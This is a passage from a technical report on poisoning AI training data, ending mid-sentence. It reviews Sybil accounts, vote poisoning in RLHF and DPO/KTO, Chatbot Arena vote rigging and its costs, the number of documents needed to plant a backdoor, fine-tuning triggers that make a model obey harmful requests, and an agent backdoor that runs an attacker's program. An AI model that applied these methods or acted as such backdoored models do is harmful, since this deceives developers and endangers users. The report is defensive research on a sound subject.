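Extra accounts can also make one contributor look more trustworthy. Zhemao, an editor of Chinese Wikipedia, spent about ten years inventing episodes of medieval Russian history. Sixth Tone's *She Spent a Decade Writing Fake Russian History. Wikipedia Just Noticed* reports that she wrote more than 200 fictional articles, totaling millions of words. One article described an invented vast silver mine in the real town of Kashin.

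Zhemao claimed to have a doctorate from Moscow State University and used at least four other accounts for support. This is close to Douceur's third problem, in which false identities vouch for each other. Zhemao used one account to pose as a doctoral student of Russian history at Peking University who knew Zhemao personally. Another had an editing history going back to 2010, but Zhemao had taken it over only in 2019, so an account's age is weak evidence of who controls it now. A real editor also gave Zhemao an award in early 2022, and the community named one of Zhemao's articles among its best. Volunteers then translated that article into English, Arabic and Russian.

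Editors checked that articles had references, but seldom checked whether an obscure Russian book supported the text. A novelist exposed the hoaxes in June 2022 after noticing that the corresponding Russian articles were much shorter or didn't exist.

Zhemao later blamed loneliness for the extra accounts and wasn't trying to change a model, so the articles weren't poisoned samples. But a developer who trained on a snapshot of Chinese Wikipedia from those years would have received whichever hoaxes existed at the time, and a day's delay for review wouldn't have kept them out. Nobody has measured what any model learned from them. The hoaxes made up less than 0.02% of the encyclopedia's articles, but probably a large share of the material available in Chinese on medieval Russian towns.

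In a small language, one person can supply much of a corpus without posing as several people. In August 2020, a Reddit user pointed out that an American teenager who didn't speak Scots had written more than 20,000 articles on Scots Wikipedia, at least a third of the total. Many consisted of English sentences with altered spellings. The teenager had started at age 12, used an ordinary account and meant well.

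Models very probably trained on this text, since Scots was one of the languages in multilingual BERT, which Google released in 2018 and trained only on Wikipedia. A cap of 1% of the articles per account would have kept out most of this contributor's work. But someone acting in bad faith could have split the same third of the encyclopedia among 34 accounts, because people can open Wikipedia accounts without giving a phone number.

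### Crowds of real people

Accounts that act together may belong to different people. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, launched on Twitter in March 2016, trained on its conversations with the public. MITRE ATLAS describes how users coordinated to feed it racist and offensive language, partly by telling it to "repeat after me". Repeating a sentence on command requires no learning, but MITRE ATLAS adds that Tay later used similar language unprompted with other people, and attributes this to what Tay had learned from the attack. According to Bursztein, users of the message board 4chan similarly left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in 2017.

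Checking identities doesn't stop this kind of attack, because each account may belong to a different person. A developer can know exactly how many people contributed and still not know how many of them are working together.

### Why federated learning may be safer

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that the literature on federated learning greatly exaggerates how many participants an attacker can control. In federated learning, a company trains a model across its users' devices. Each device trains the model on its own data and sends the resulting change, called an update, to the company's server, which averages the updates. Google uses this method to improve next-word prediction in its keyboard app, Gboard.

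Papers on poisoning attacks had assumed an attacker might control up to 25% of the devices. For Gboard, with about a billion installations, that means 250 million phones. At the researchers' estimate of $25 per phone, buying them would cost $6.25 billion. Hacking other people's phones would avoid that cost, but the attacker would have to evade antivirus software and Android's security checks and keep up with changes to the app. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that anyone with such access could instead use it to commit bank fraud or steal passwords.

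They consider 0.1% of devices a realistic maximum for an attacker who only puts false data on them, and 0.01% for one who breaks into them and forges their updates. They tested attacks meant to lower a model's overall accuracy on three standard datasets: handwritten characters, small photographs and shopping records. The table shows accuracy when the server averages the updates without any defence.

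| Dataset | No attack | False data on 0.1% of devices | Forged updates from 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwriting) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR10 (photographs) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The researchers call this "highly robust". That seems right for false data but generous for forged updates, which lowered accuracy by about ten points on the handwriting dataset. Their claim is better supported when simple defences are in place, such as shrinking any update that exceeds a fixed size. Attackers who controlled 1% of the devices then lowered accuracy by less than one point in most tests. A limit on how much data each device contributes also worked well against false data.

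For these results, Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the company already prevents Sybil attacks, the kind described in this section. They write that a company facing millions of fake accounts should improve its checks before it uses federated learning at all. The low percentages therefore apply to systems with good identity checks and can't be used to show that an open website has few fake accounts.

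The argument still applies to some web accounts. If a platform has a billion active users and limits the influence of each, 1,000 fake accounts are only 0.0001% of the total and could hardly affect a model's overall accuracy. To control 0.1%, an attacker would need a million accounts. Verifying them at US prices would cost about $260,000, roughly a hundredth of the $25 million that a million phones would cost. But a million accounts acting together would be hard to hide, and buying so many might well push up the price.

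On a forum with 20,000 honest contributors, however, 1,000 fake accounts would be nearly 5% of the total. The argument is also weaker when an attacker wants to plant a backdoor or a claim about an obscure subject, because the number of poisoned samples should then be compared with the few honest samples on that subject, or with a fixed number such as the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Shejwalkar and colleagues excluded such targeted attacks from their study.

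A company that runs federated learning can limit each device's contribution because each update arrives at its server separately. But a developer who downloads a forum from Common Crawl gets pages that mix many people's posts. Even if the usernames survive text extraction, the developer can't see the phone numbers, IP addresses or login times that the forum's owner could use to link one person's accounts.

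## Ratings and conversations that chatbots are trained on

A company that runs a chatbot operates the user accounts, so it has records of what each one has done, which someone downloading a forum lacks. It also chooses which conversations to train on. But it collects text and votes from anyone who opens the site, including attackers.

### From a vote to a trained model

Some conversations reach training through a human reviewer. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, reviewers read a subset of chats, judge whether the answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. This leaves an attacker little influence, because the reviewer decides what the right answer is.

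Votes have a more direct effect. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, describe the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

1. The developer fine-tunes a model on example conversations.
2. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one.
3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, on these choices. It gives any answer a score, r, that predicts how much people would like it.
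4. The chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the chatbot to earn higher scores. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from the model of step 1.

For each pair of answers in step 3, training reduces

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ converts the gap between the scores into the probability that a person prefers the chosen answer. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. When an attacker picks the worse answer, the two scores are swapped in the formula, and training raises the worse answer's score relative to the better one's.

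Developers can also skip the reward model and train the chatbot on the votes directly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses choices between two answers, and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) uses a single thumbs up or down. Both make the chatbot more likely to give answers that people liked and less likely to give answers they disliked.

An ordinary chatbot user controls only the prompt and the vote, because the chatbot writes the answers. This gives an attacker less control than on the web, where they write the whole poisoned page.

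### Company policies

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all use consumer conversations for training. The terms are in OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, Google's notice and Meta's public statement about its training data.

| Company | Default for consumer chats | Can users opt out? | What happens when a user rates an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
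| OpenAI | Training on | Yes | OpenAI may train on the whole conversation, even after an opt-out |
| Anthropic | User's choice, with the switch preset to on | Yes | Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it |
| Google | Training on for adults | Yes | Google may use the last 24 hours of chats, even after an opt-out |
| Meta | Training on | Only in Brazil and Europe | Meta collects the feedback along with the chat |

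Anthropic's policy describes the choice but not the default setting, which Tech2Geek reports in its guide to the pop-up that Anthropic showed users. Google stated in March 2025 that it saved adults' activity by default, and *Google AI Privacy Settings Guide* (Martisiute, 2026) found the setting still on by default in July 2026. The exceptions for Brazil and Europe come from a 2024 Axios article, *Meta's AI feasts on user data*, and may have changed since. PolitiFact reported in November 2025 that people who use Meta's chatbot can't opt out. Meta's revised privacy policy covers feedback, according to *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025).

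Business customers usually get different terms. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* excludes their data from training by default. People who use ChatGPT without signing in get the same training switch as account holders, which implies that OpenAI may train on their chats too. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic states in these policies how many votes enter a training set or how much weight each one has.

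### Backdoors through preference data

Rando and Tramèr tested what a malicious annotator could do. They used an open dataset from Anthropic in which people had tried to provoke harmful answers and then picked the less harmful of two. In some conversations, the researchers added a trigger word to the prompt and swapped the chosen and rejected answers. They wanted a chatbot that refused harmful requests unless the prompt contained the trigger. They trained versions of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

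The reward model was easy to corrupt. Without poisoned data, the smaller version scored the harmless answer higher in 73% of test pairs. With 212 poisoned conversations, or 0.5% of the dataset, that fell to 42.5% when the trigger was present, so the harmful answer scored higher more often than not. When the trigger was absent, the figure was 74.5%.

The chatbot itself was harder to corrupt. At both sizes, the backdoor appeared only when 5% of the conversations, about 2,100, were poisoned. In step 4, the chatbot must produce a harmful answer by chance, without an example to copy, before the reward model can give it a high score. More poisoned prompts give it more chances to do so. A backdoor limited to the topic of murder needed only 3%.

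Rando and Tramèr think poisoning 5% of the data is probably impractical for an attacker. That depends on whether the number of poisoned conversations matters or their share of the dataset. When they ran step 4 twice on data with 3% poison, the backdoor worked, but less well than after one run with 5%. They took this as a sign that the share matters more than the number of poisoned prompts the model sees. But all their tests used the same dataset of about 42,500 conversations, so the number and the share rose together. The results therefore don't show whether an attacker would need 2,100 votes or 500,000 in a dataset of ten million.

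The researchers also assumed that nobody checks the labels, that the developer uses the same prompts in steps 3 and 4, and that the person who writes a prompt also ranks the answers. A company can have different annotators write the prompts and rank the answers. It can't separate these jobs when it collects ratings through a thumbs-up button, because users rate their own conversations.

*CleanRM* (2026) reports that reward models memorise errors in noisy feedback and pass them on to the chatbot. To make the reward more reliable, it also trains the reward model on a small set of clean feedback. A chatbot trained this way refused harmful requests disguised as role-play, while chatbots trained with ordinary reward models or four earlier methods for handling noise complied. These are selected examples, and an attacker's labels could be more consistent than noise, which might make them harder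 to correct.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) argues that Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), another algorithm for step 4, is essentially immune to poisoned preferences because it scores answers by rules that a program can check, so no outside votes enter training. This is a good argument for checkable rewards, but GRPO can also run without them, as in the *CleanRM* experiments, which used it with reward models trained on noisy feedback. Companies still have a use for votes because a program that can check a sum or run code can't easily judge whether advice was tactful.

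### What one user's votes can do

Rando and Tramèr's attacker worked as an annotator, but the attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) is an ordinary user who can only write prompts and vote on responses. Such a user can't upvote a false answer unless the chatbot gives one, so the researchers asked the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one. They then upvoted the false statement and downvoted the true one.

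The choice is random because the model has to give the false statement before anyone can upvote it, but an upvote would change little if the model always gave it. In tests of the prompts alone, OpenAI's GPT-5 gave the false statement 43% of the time.

The researchers then used KTO to train Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 rated answers, 200 of them poisoned. The table shows how often the trained model gave the attacker's answer.

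| Subject | Choice between two statements | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | 65%, up from 5% | Returned to its earlier answers |
| False financial news | 80.7%, up from 34% | Returned to its earlier answers |
| Insecure program code | 53% | 60% |

The model's general knowledge scores stayed about the same, so a standard test wouldn't have revealed the attack. The financial news attack also worked when diluted. With 100 poisoned votes among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned votes matters more than their share of the total, as Souly and colleagues found in pretraining. But 10,000 votes is far fewer than a company with a billion users could collect, and the unpoisoned model already chose the false headline a third of the time.

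People rarely ask a chatbot to choose between two prepared statements, so the open questions are the better test. On the invented animal and the financial news, the attack failed even with 2,000 poisoned votes in a set of 5,000. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned votes in a set of 10,000, the false claim appeared in 16% of answers. DPO gave weaker results than KTO, about 11% when the model had to choose and 5% on open questions. Hillel and colleagues call the effects of the two methods comparable, which is hard to accept given KTO's 65%.

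The insecure code is more worrying. The model had learned the insecure pattern before the attack, so the votes only had to make it more common. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this is easier than teaching the model a fact that contradicts what it has learned.

One person could cast 200 votes in a few hours. A company that reviewed the votes would find 200 prompts asking for a random choice between the same statements, and could easily discard them. The experiment didn't include such a check, and the researchers acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't evaluate.

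### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, is a public website that ranks language models. A visitor enters a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site then reveals which models they were.

A leaderboard is not a training set, and a vote there changes no model's parameters. But developers can train on the votes afterwards. LMArena has published more than 100,000 of them as an open dataset, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes further data that the site gives to developers such as Cohere. Each record contains what a reward model learns from: a prompt, two answers and a choice. Even the formula is the same. The site estimates a score ξ for each model so that

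P(A beats B) = σ(ξ_A − ξ_B),

whereas a reward model gives a score to each answer.

A vote cast only to raise a model's rank isn't a poisoned sample as defined here, because the voter isn't trying to change a trained model. But a model trained on that vote would still learn from a false preference.

In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), researchers from Google, UC Berkeley and other institutions estimated how many votes an attacker would need to manipulate a leaderboard. They first trained simple classifiers to recognise a chosen model from the words in its answers, with over 95% accuracy for most models. Starting from 1.7 million real votes, they then simulated an attacker who voted for that model whenever it appeared and abstained otherwise.

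| Change in rank | Votes | Prompts entered |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker has to submit many more prompts than votes because each of the 129 models appears in only about 1.6% of battles.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to raise a model's rank by rigging votes in battles between other models. Chatbot Arena calculates all scores together, so a vote against a close rival also helps the target model. When the attacker knew which models were competing, 20,000 rigged votes raised the target by about ten places on average, compared with four when the votes were limited to the target's own battles. In a more realistic simulation with 25 models, the average gain was three to five places.

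In one attack simulated in the newest study, *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), voters wrote every prompt in the language that suited their chosen model best and then voted honestly. A check for dishonest votes would not detect this, and the prompts would also favour similar models in any later test that reused them. Strategic voting, which does involve false votes, moved a model two or three places with under 2% of the 100,000 votes in the dataset. Estimates vary with the method, and *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures* (2025) cites an earlier result in which 10% bad votes moved a model by up to five places.

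### The site's countermeasures

Chatbot Arena already had bot protection, rate limits and a check for malicious users, and it discarded votes when an answer revealed a model's name. The Google and Berkeley team reported its findings to the site's operators in August 2024 and worked with them on further defences, including logins and CAPTCHAs. In January 2025, the operators said they knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard.

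The team estimated that an attack would cost $440 if the site had no defences, nearly all of it for training the classifiers. If the site counted only prompts that nobody had used before, each prompt would cost the attacker about $2.20, because it would need a new classifier. Moving a model from second to first would then cost about $99,000. That estimate may be too high, because Min and colleagues trained one classifier for 25 models, and it correctly identified 79% of answers to prompts that were not in its training data.

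Checking each user's votes against normal behaviour catches careless attackers. But attackers can blend in by voting according to the public ranking whenever the chatbot they are targeting is absent. One proposed defence is to publish a slightly wrong ranking, so that anyone who copies it stands out. More distortion catches more attackers but makes the leaderboard less useful.

Min and colleagues tried discarding votes that went against a strong favourite. Even with the strictest setting, rigging moved a model up six or seven places. Such a filter also discards honest votes for a weaker model that gave the better answer.

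### Attacks on real chatbots

Nobody has publicly documented an attacker changing a current commercial chatbot through votes or conversations. The closest precedents are two older cases, Microsoft's Tay and the false reports to Gmail's spam filter. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence of safety, because usually only the company can see the votes.

Learning from user feedback can cause problems even without an attacker. Hillel and colleagues cite OpenAI's April 2025 disclosure about GPT-4o's sycophancy, its tendency to flatter and agree with users, as an example of the risks.

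### Why the company's control is partial

A company can decide how likely any one vote is to enter training. Suppose it receives 50 million votes a month and trains on 500,000 drawn at random. Each vote then has a 1 in 100 chance of being included, so an attacker who wants 200 poisoned votes in the training set has to cast about 20,000. If the company also counts at most ten votes per account, the attacker needs about 2,000 accounts. With these illustrative figures, two simple rules could turn an afternoon's work for one person into a much larger operation. The rules still don't cap the number of poisoned votes, because the company can't be sure how many accounts one person has.

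Privacy rules make it harder to count each person's votes. Anthropic removes the link between feedback and the user's identity before using it, and doesn't combine the feedback with that user's other conversations. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* describes the same separation for ordinary chats. This protects users, but the people who assemble the training data may not be able to see that one account supplied 500 of the votes. A company could limit the number of votes per account before removing the link, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI mentions such a limit in these policies.

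Separating chats from accounts also makes it harder to remove an attacker's chats afterwards. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, and keeps the reviewed chats for up to three years. If Google later caught an attacker, it couldn't use the account to find those chats unless it had kept another record linking them.

Votes are also hard to judge one at a time, because honest people disagree. A vote for insecure code may come from an attacker or from a beginner who was pleased that the program ran. Filtering out harmful prompts doesn't solve the problem either, because, as Rando and Tramèr point out, developers collect such prompts to teach a chatbot to refuse them.

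A company has even less control over votes it gets from elsewhere. When it trains on a public dataset such as LMArena's, it depends on whatever checks the site made.

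## How many poisoned samples an attack needs

A few hundred poisoned votes or web pages may be a serious threat or a negligible one, depending on whether the number an attack needs grows with the training set. If an attack needs a fixed share of the data, a developer can dilute it by collecting more. But extra data doesn't protect against an attack that needs only a fixed number of samples, and a larger crawl gives attackers more places to plant them.

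The table compares the two possibilities for documents of 1,680 tokens, the average length in Souly and colleagues' main experiments. The 15-trillion-token corpus is an example.

| Tokens in the corpus | Documents needed if the number is fixed at 250 | Documents needed if the share is fixed at 0.001% of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion | 250 | 71 |
| 260 billion | 250 | about 1,550 |
| 15 trillion | 250 | about 89,000 |

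The fixed share is easier to reach in a small corpus. Reaching it in the largest corpus takes more than twice as many pages as DFRLab found from the English Pravda site in all of Common Crawl.

### Seventy-two models

Souly and colleagues kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while the models and their training sets grew, whereas earlier pretraining studies had mostly assumed that the attacker controls a percentage of the data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data for each of these eight set-ups and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

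Each poisoned document consisted of up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. The aim was to make a model write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. To test this, the researchers had each model continue 300 prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is high when a language model assigns a text low probability, and a rise of 50 meant noticeably worse text.

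The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, so the threshold for this attack lies between 100 and 250. The 13-billion-parameter model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, yet a similar number of poisoned documents installed the backdoor in both.

The runs with half and double the data make it possible to separate the effects of model size and corpus size, which otherwise rise together. For the two smaller models, a fourfold difference in the amount of clean text had little effect on the attack.

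### Spreading the poison out

The same result held for a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues inserted it into a half-trained copy of Pythia, a model with 6.9 billion parameters, at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. Models trained on the same number of poisoned samples switched language about equally often, whatever the rate.

The number of poisoned samples needed depended on how many were in each batch, the group of samples that the training program uses to make one adjustment to the model. Each batch here held 1,024 samples. The attack needed more poisoned samples when they filled half of a batch than when they filled a tenth. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate adjustments based on poisoned samples. Putting 500 poisoned samples in one batch produces only one such adjustment, instead of the 500 produced by spreading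 them across 500 batches. In an extreme test with fully poisoned batches, the backdoor worked well after four batches, or about 4,100 samples.

Developers shuffle their data, so 250 poisoned documents in a corpus of 260 billion tokens would nearly all land in different batches, which favours an attacker on the web.

Clean text that came before the poison gave no protection. The researchers inserted fully poisoned batches at three points in Pythia's training, the last almost at the end, and four batches were enough to create a backdoor each time. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. It faded at different speeds depending on how the researchers had mixed in the poison, even though every version had worked almost perfectly at first. They tried only three mixtures and drew no conclusion about which kind lasts longest.

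### Smaller numbers in fine-tuning

Attacks on fine-tuning need even fewer poisoned samples. Souly and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to plant the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo. It worked more than 80% of the time with 50 to 90 poisoned samples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The share of the data that had to be poisoned therefore fell about a hundredfold from the smallest dataset to the largest.

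They also fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, and fitted a formula to the results:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k)

Here n is the number of examples in the dataset and k is the number of poisoned ones. As k rises, 0.86^k shrinks towards zero and the success rate approaches its maximum of 86%. According to this formula, a 50% success rate requires about 17 poisoned samples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers warn that many other formulas would fit the same results, so applying this one to a far larger dataset would be unwise.

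The number of poisoned samples needed also depends on the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment to the model is. In a test on GPT-3.5 Turbo with 1,000 examples, lowering the learning rate to a sixteenth of its original value raised that number from 20 to 90.

*PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) got results with only ten poisoned examples, added to 1,000 ordinary ones and used to fine-tune 12 open models with 2 billion to 32 billion parameters. The attack was meant to make a model mention a year, animal, place or name chosen by the attacker whenever a user gave it a particular task, such as writing a poem from a title. It used no trigger string.

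The researchers tried 16 versions of the attack on every model. For 11 of the 12 models, the best version succeeded more than 70% of the time. The average success rate across all versions and models was 38.8%, which better indicates what an attacker could expect without testing versions first. On unrelated tasks, the planted word appeared in only 0.47% of answers on average, so a developer who tested those tasks would probably miss the attack.

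Repetition helps explain how ten examples could be enough. Sun and colleagues made six passes through the training data, so they trained each model on every poisoned example six times. Examples that contained the planted word five times worked about twice as well as those that contained it once. Success fell from 34% for 100-word answers to 12% for 1,000-word answers. Model size had no consistent effect.

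The main experiments always used about 1,000 clean examples, so ten poisoned ones made up about 1% of the dataset. These tests therefore don't show that ten would be enough in a dataset of 100,000.

### Why more clean text may not dilute a trigger

Souly and colleagues describe two opposing effects of model size. A larger model normally trains on more clean text, which could dilute the poison, but it also learns more from each example. If the two effects roughly cancel out, the number of poisoned samples needed stays about the same as models grow.

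Their own results suggest there was little dilution for larger models to offset. Model size stayed the same in the runs with half and double the data, so a larger model's ability to learn from fewer examples can't explain why extra clean text made so little difference. The same is true of the fine-tuning tests. If dilution is that weak, larger models might eventually need fewer poisoned samples than small ones, though the 72 models show no clear decline in that number.

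A likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding a million ordinary pages gives the model almost no examples of normal writing after it. This is an inference, and a good test would use a trigger that also appears regularly in clean text.

Applying the result to the largest commercial models also requires a large extrapolation. Souly and colleagues tested corpora of up to 260 billion tokens, and a corpus of 15 trillion would be nearly 60 times larger. The flat trend is good evidence that developers shouldn't rely on dilution, but it doesn't establish that 250 documents would be enough at that size.

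### Surviving later training

The 72 models were base models. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* tested whether poison survives the later training that turns a base model into a chatbot. The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then fine-tuned the models on clean, helpful and safe conversations and trained them on clean preference data.

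| Planted behaviour | Trigger | Result after the later training |
|---|---|---|
| Answering with gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of answers |
| Repeating private text from the prompt | Yes | Persisted, and more strongly in larger models |
| Favouring a product or a false fact | No | Persisted |
| Obeying harmful requests | Yes | No measurable increase in unsafe answers |

The researchers then lowered the poisoning rate for the gibberish attack. The attack worked about as well at 0.01% as at 0.1%, and it still clearly worked at 0.001%. Every model trained on the same amount of text, so 0.001% always meant a million tokens. The experiment therefore can't show whether the rate or the number of poisoned tokens matters, although people often quote the 0.001% result as a rate.

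The threshold in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* was between 100,000 and a million tokens. This agrees fairly well with the 72 models, where it was between 168,000 tokens (100 documents) and 420,000 (250 documents). The two studies differ much more in the number of documents, because the earlier figure comes from documents with only 256 bytes of gibberish each, so a million tokens probably meant several thousand of them. A limit of 250 documents might therefore be too strict or too lenient, depending on their length.

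Souly and colleagues found that later training could weaken a backdoor. Training the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 examples of German questions answered in English almost eliminated its language-switching backdoor. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples brought the backdoor's success rate below 30%.

This test was easy for the defender because the examples taught the opposite of the planted behaviour. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted usually can't write such examples. Harmful requests are an exception, since safety training already teaches models to refuse them. That may be why the harmful-request backdoor disappeared in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* while the one for gibberish, which nobody trains a model to avoid, survived.

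### Backdoors in agents

An agent is a language model that can act through other software, for example by running commands on a computer. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a backdoor that would make an agent download and run an attacker's program. They trained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then turned the models into command-line agents using only clean data.

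One trigger was a rare string, which an attacker would have to put somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur on a victim's computer without the attacker doing anything. Each agent got 32 attempts at every prompt, and a prompt counted as a success if at least one attempt produced the malicious command. The table shows average success rates over three runs.

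| Trigger | Parameters | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |
| File path | 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
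| File path | 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |

With the rare string, success was close to zero after pretraining and rose only when the researchers fine-tuned the models on clean data. Hu and colleagues explain that a base model hasn't yet learned the conversation format used in the prompts. Fine-tuning taught the model that format, which let it act on the association it had learned earlier. A developer who tested only the base model could easily miss such a backdoor.

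The 4-billion-parameter model with the file-path trigger is an exception, but its 30.2% average comes from three runs that ranged from 1.3% to 85%. The 32 attempts also make the final figures look high. In a single attempt, that model produced the command about 51% of the time with the file path and about 2% of the time with the rare string.

The attack's success depended heavily on how the poisoned documents were written. The rates in the table come from documents that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact, in ordinary technical prose. When the documents were instead sample conversations showing the behaviour, the largest model's final success rate with the file path was 3.2% rather than 92.7%. A sample count from one experiment may therefore be far too high or too low for an attack whose poison is written differently.

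These attacks used roughly 500,000 documents of about 200 tokens each, or 0.1% of the corpus. When Hu and colleagues tried 250, the attack failed in all five runs, including one on a 4-billion-parameter model. Souly and colleagues succeeded with 250 documents, but theirs contained about eight times as much text, and their task was easier. When Hu and colleagues used 2,500 documents, slightly more text than in the 72-model experiment, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts in the 4-billion-parameter agent.

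Three runs with 50,000 poisoned documents each come closest to testing whether this attack depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data. All three used the rare string, and each model trained on a corpus suited to its size.

| Parameters | Tokens in the corpus | Poisoning rate by tokens | Final success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% |
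| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% |

The attack succeeded less often on the largest model than on the middle one, even though larger models were more vulnerable elsewhere in the study, so the number of poisoned samples alone doesn't explain the results. The poisoning rate alone doesn't either, because the smallest model didn't have the highest attack success. Each row is a single run, and repeated runs of the main experiment differed widely, so these results can't settle the question for agents.

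### False claims

Samples that teach a model a false claim compete with true statements in the same corpus, while samples that teach it a rare trigger have no such competition. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber et al., 2025) studied false claims in medicine. As quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, Alber and colleagues replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation, and harmful content rose by 4.8%. The misinformation consisted of 2,000 articles, which a language model could write for $5.

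*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports that the poisoned models scored as well as before on ordinary language benchmarks, so these tests didn't reveal the damage. TechSpot reports that, at the same poisoning rate, over 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information. This needn't conflict with the 4.8% figure, because 4.8% describes an increase and a model can give wrong answers without any poison.

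In a passage quoted by TechSpot, Alber and colleagues also estimate that attacking Llama 2 70B, which trained on 2 trillion tokens, would require 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. That is 20 times as many articles as in the experiment at 100 billion tokens, for 20 times as much text, so the estimate assumes that the attacker needs a fixed share of the training data. If a fixed number were enough, 2,000 articles would be enough for the larger model too. The experiment doesn't show which assumption is right, though at these prices the difference matters more for detection than for cost.

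As with fake film ratings, the number of poisoned samples an attack needs probably depends mainly on how much honest material there is on the same subject. If 2,000 false articles about a treatment are added to 200,000 honest ones, they make up about 1% of the total, but if there are only 500 honest ones, they make up 80%. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* shows that coverage in the Pile is uneven, with terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure among the most frequent and the names of specific medications among the rarest.

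If this is right, a larger corpus helps only when it adds more honest text on the subject under attack. Graf and colleagues used comments to shift models' brand preferences, and a higher poisoning rate usually moved their base models further, which is consistent with this. A direct test would hold the number of false articles fixed and vary the number of honest ones.

### General damage

Some attackers may simply want to make a model worse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied how much a model's predictions on ordinary text suffer as the poisoning rate rises. They trained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on clean text mixed with gibberish or with passages that switched to French. Over the range they tested, the results roughly followed

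damage ≈ C × ε^a

where damage is the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, ε is the poisoning rate by tokens, and C and a are numbers fitted to the results. The exponent a determines how well dilution works. If a developer makes the rate a hundred times lower, the damage falls to a tenth when a is 0.5, to a hundredth when a is 1, and to a ten-thousandth when a is 2.

Halder and colleagues prove that the exponent a should normally be 2 if the model responds smoothly to small amounts of poison. Shifting a model slightly from its best settings adds very little error, because the extra error grows with the square of the shift. But the measured exponents weren't whole numbers, so they looked for a reason.

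They found one in a simplified model, a form of linear regression in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. The learning method puts a cap on how much any one example can count. A high cap keeps more of the information in rare genuine examples, but it also gives each poisoned example more influence. The best cap depends on the poisoning rate, and this trade-off produces fractional exponents. If q describes how quickly extreme examples become rarer, then

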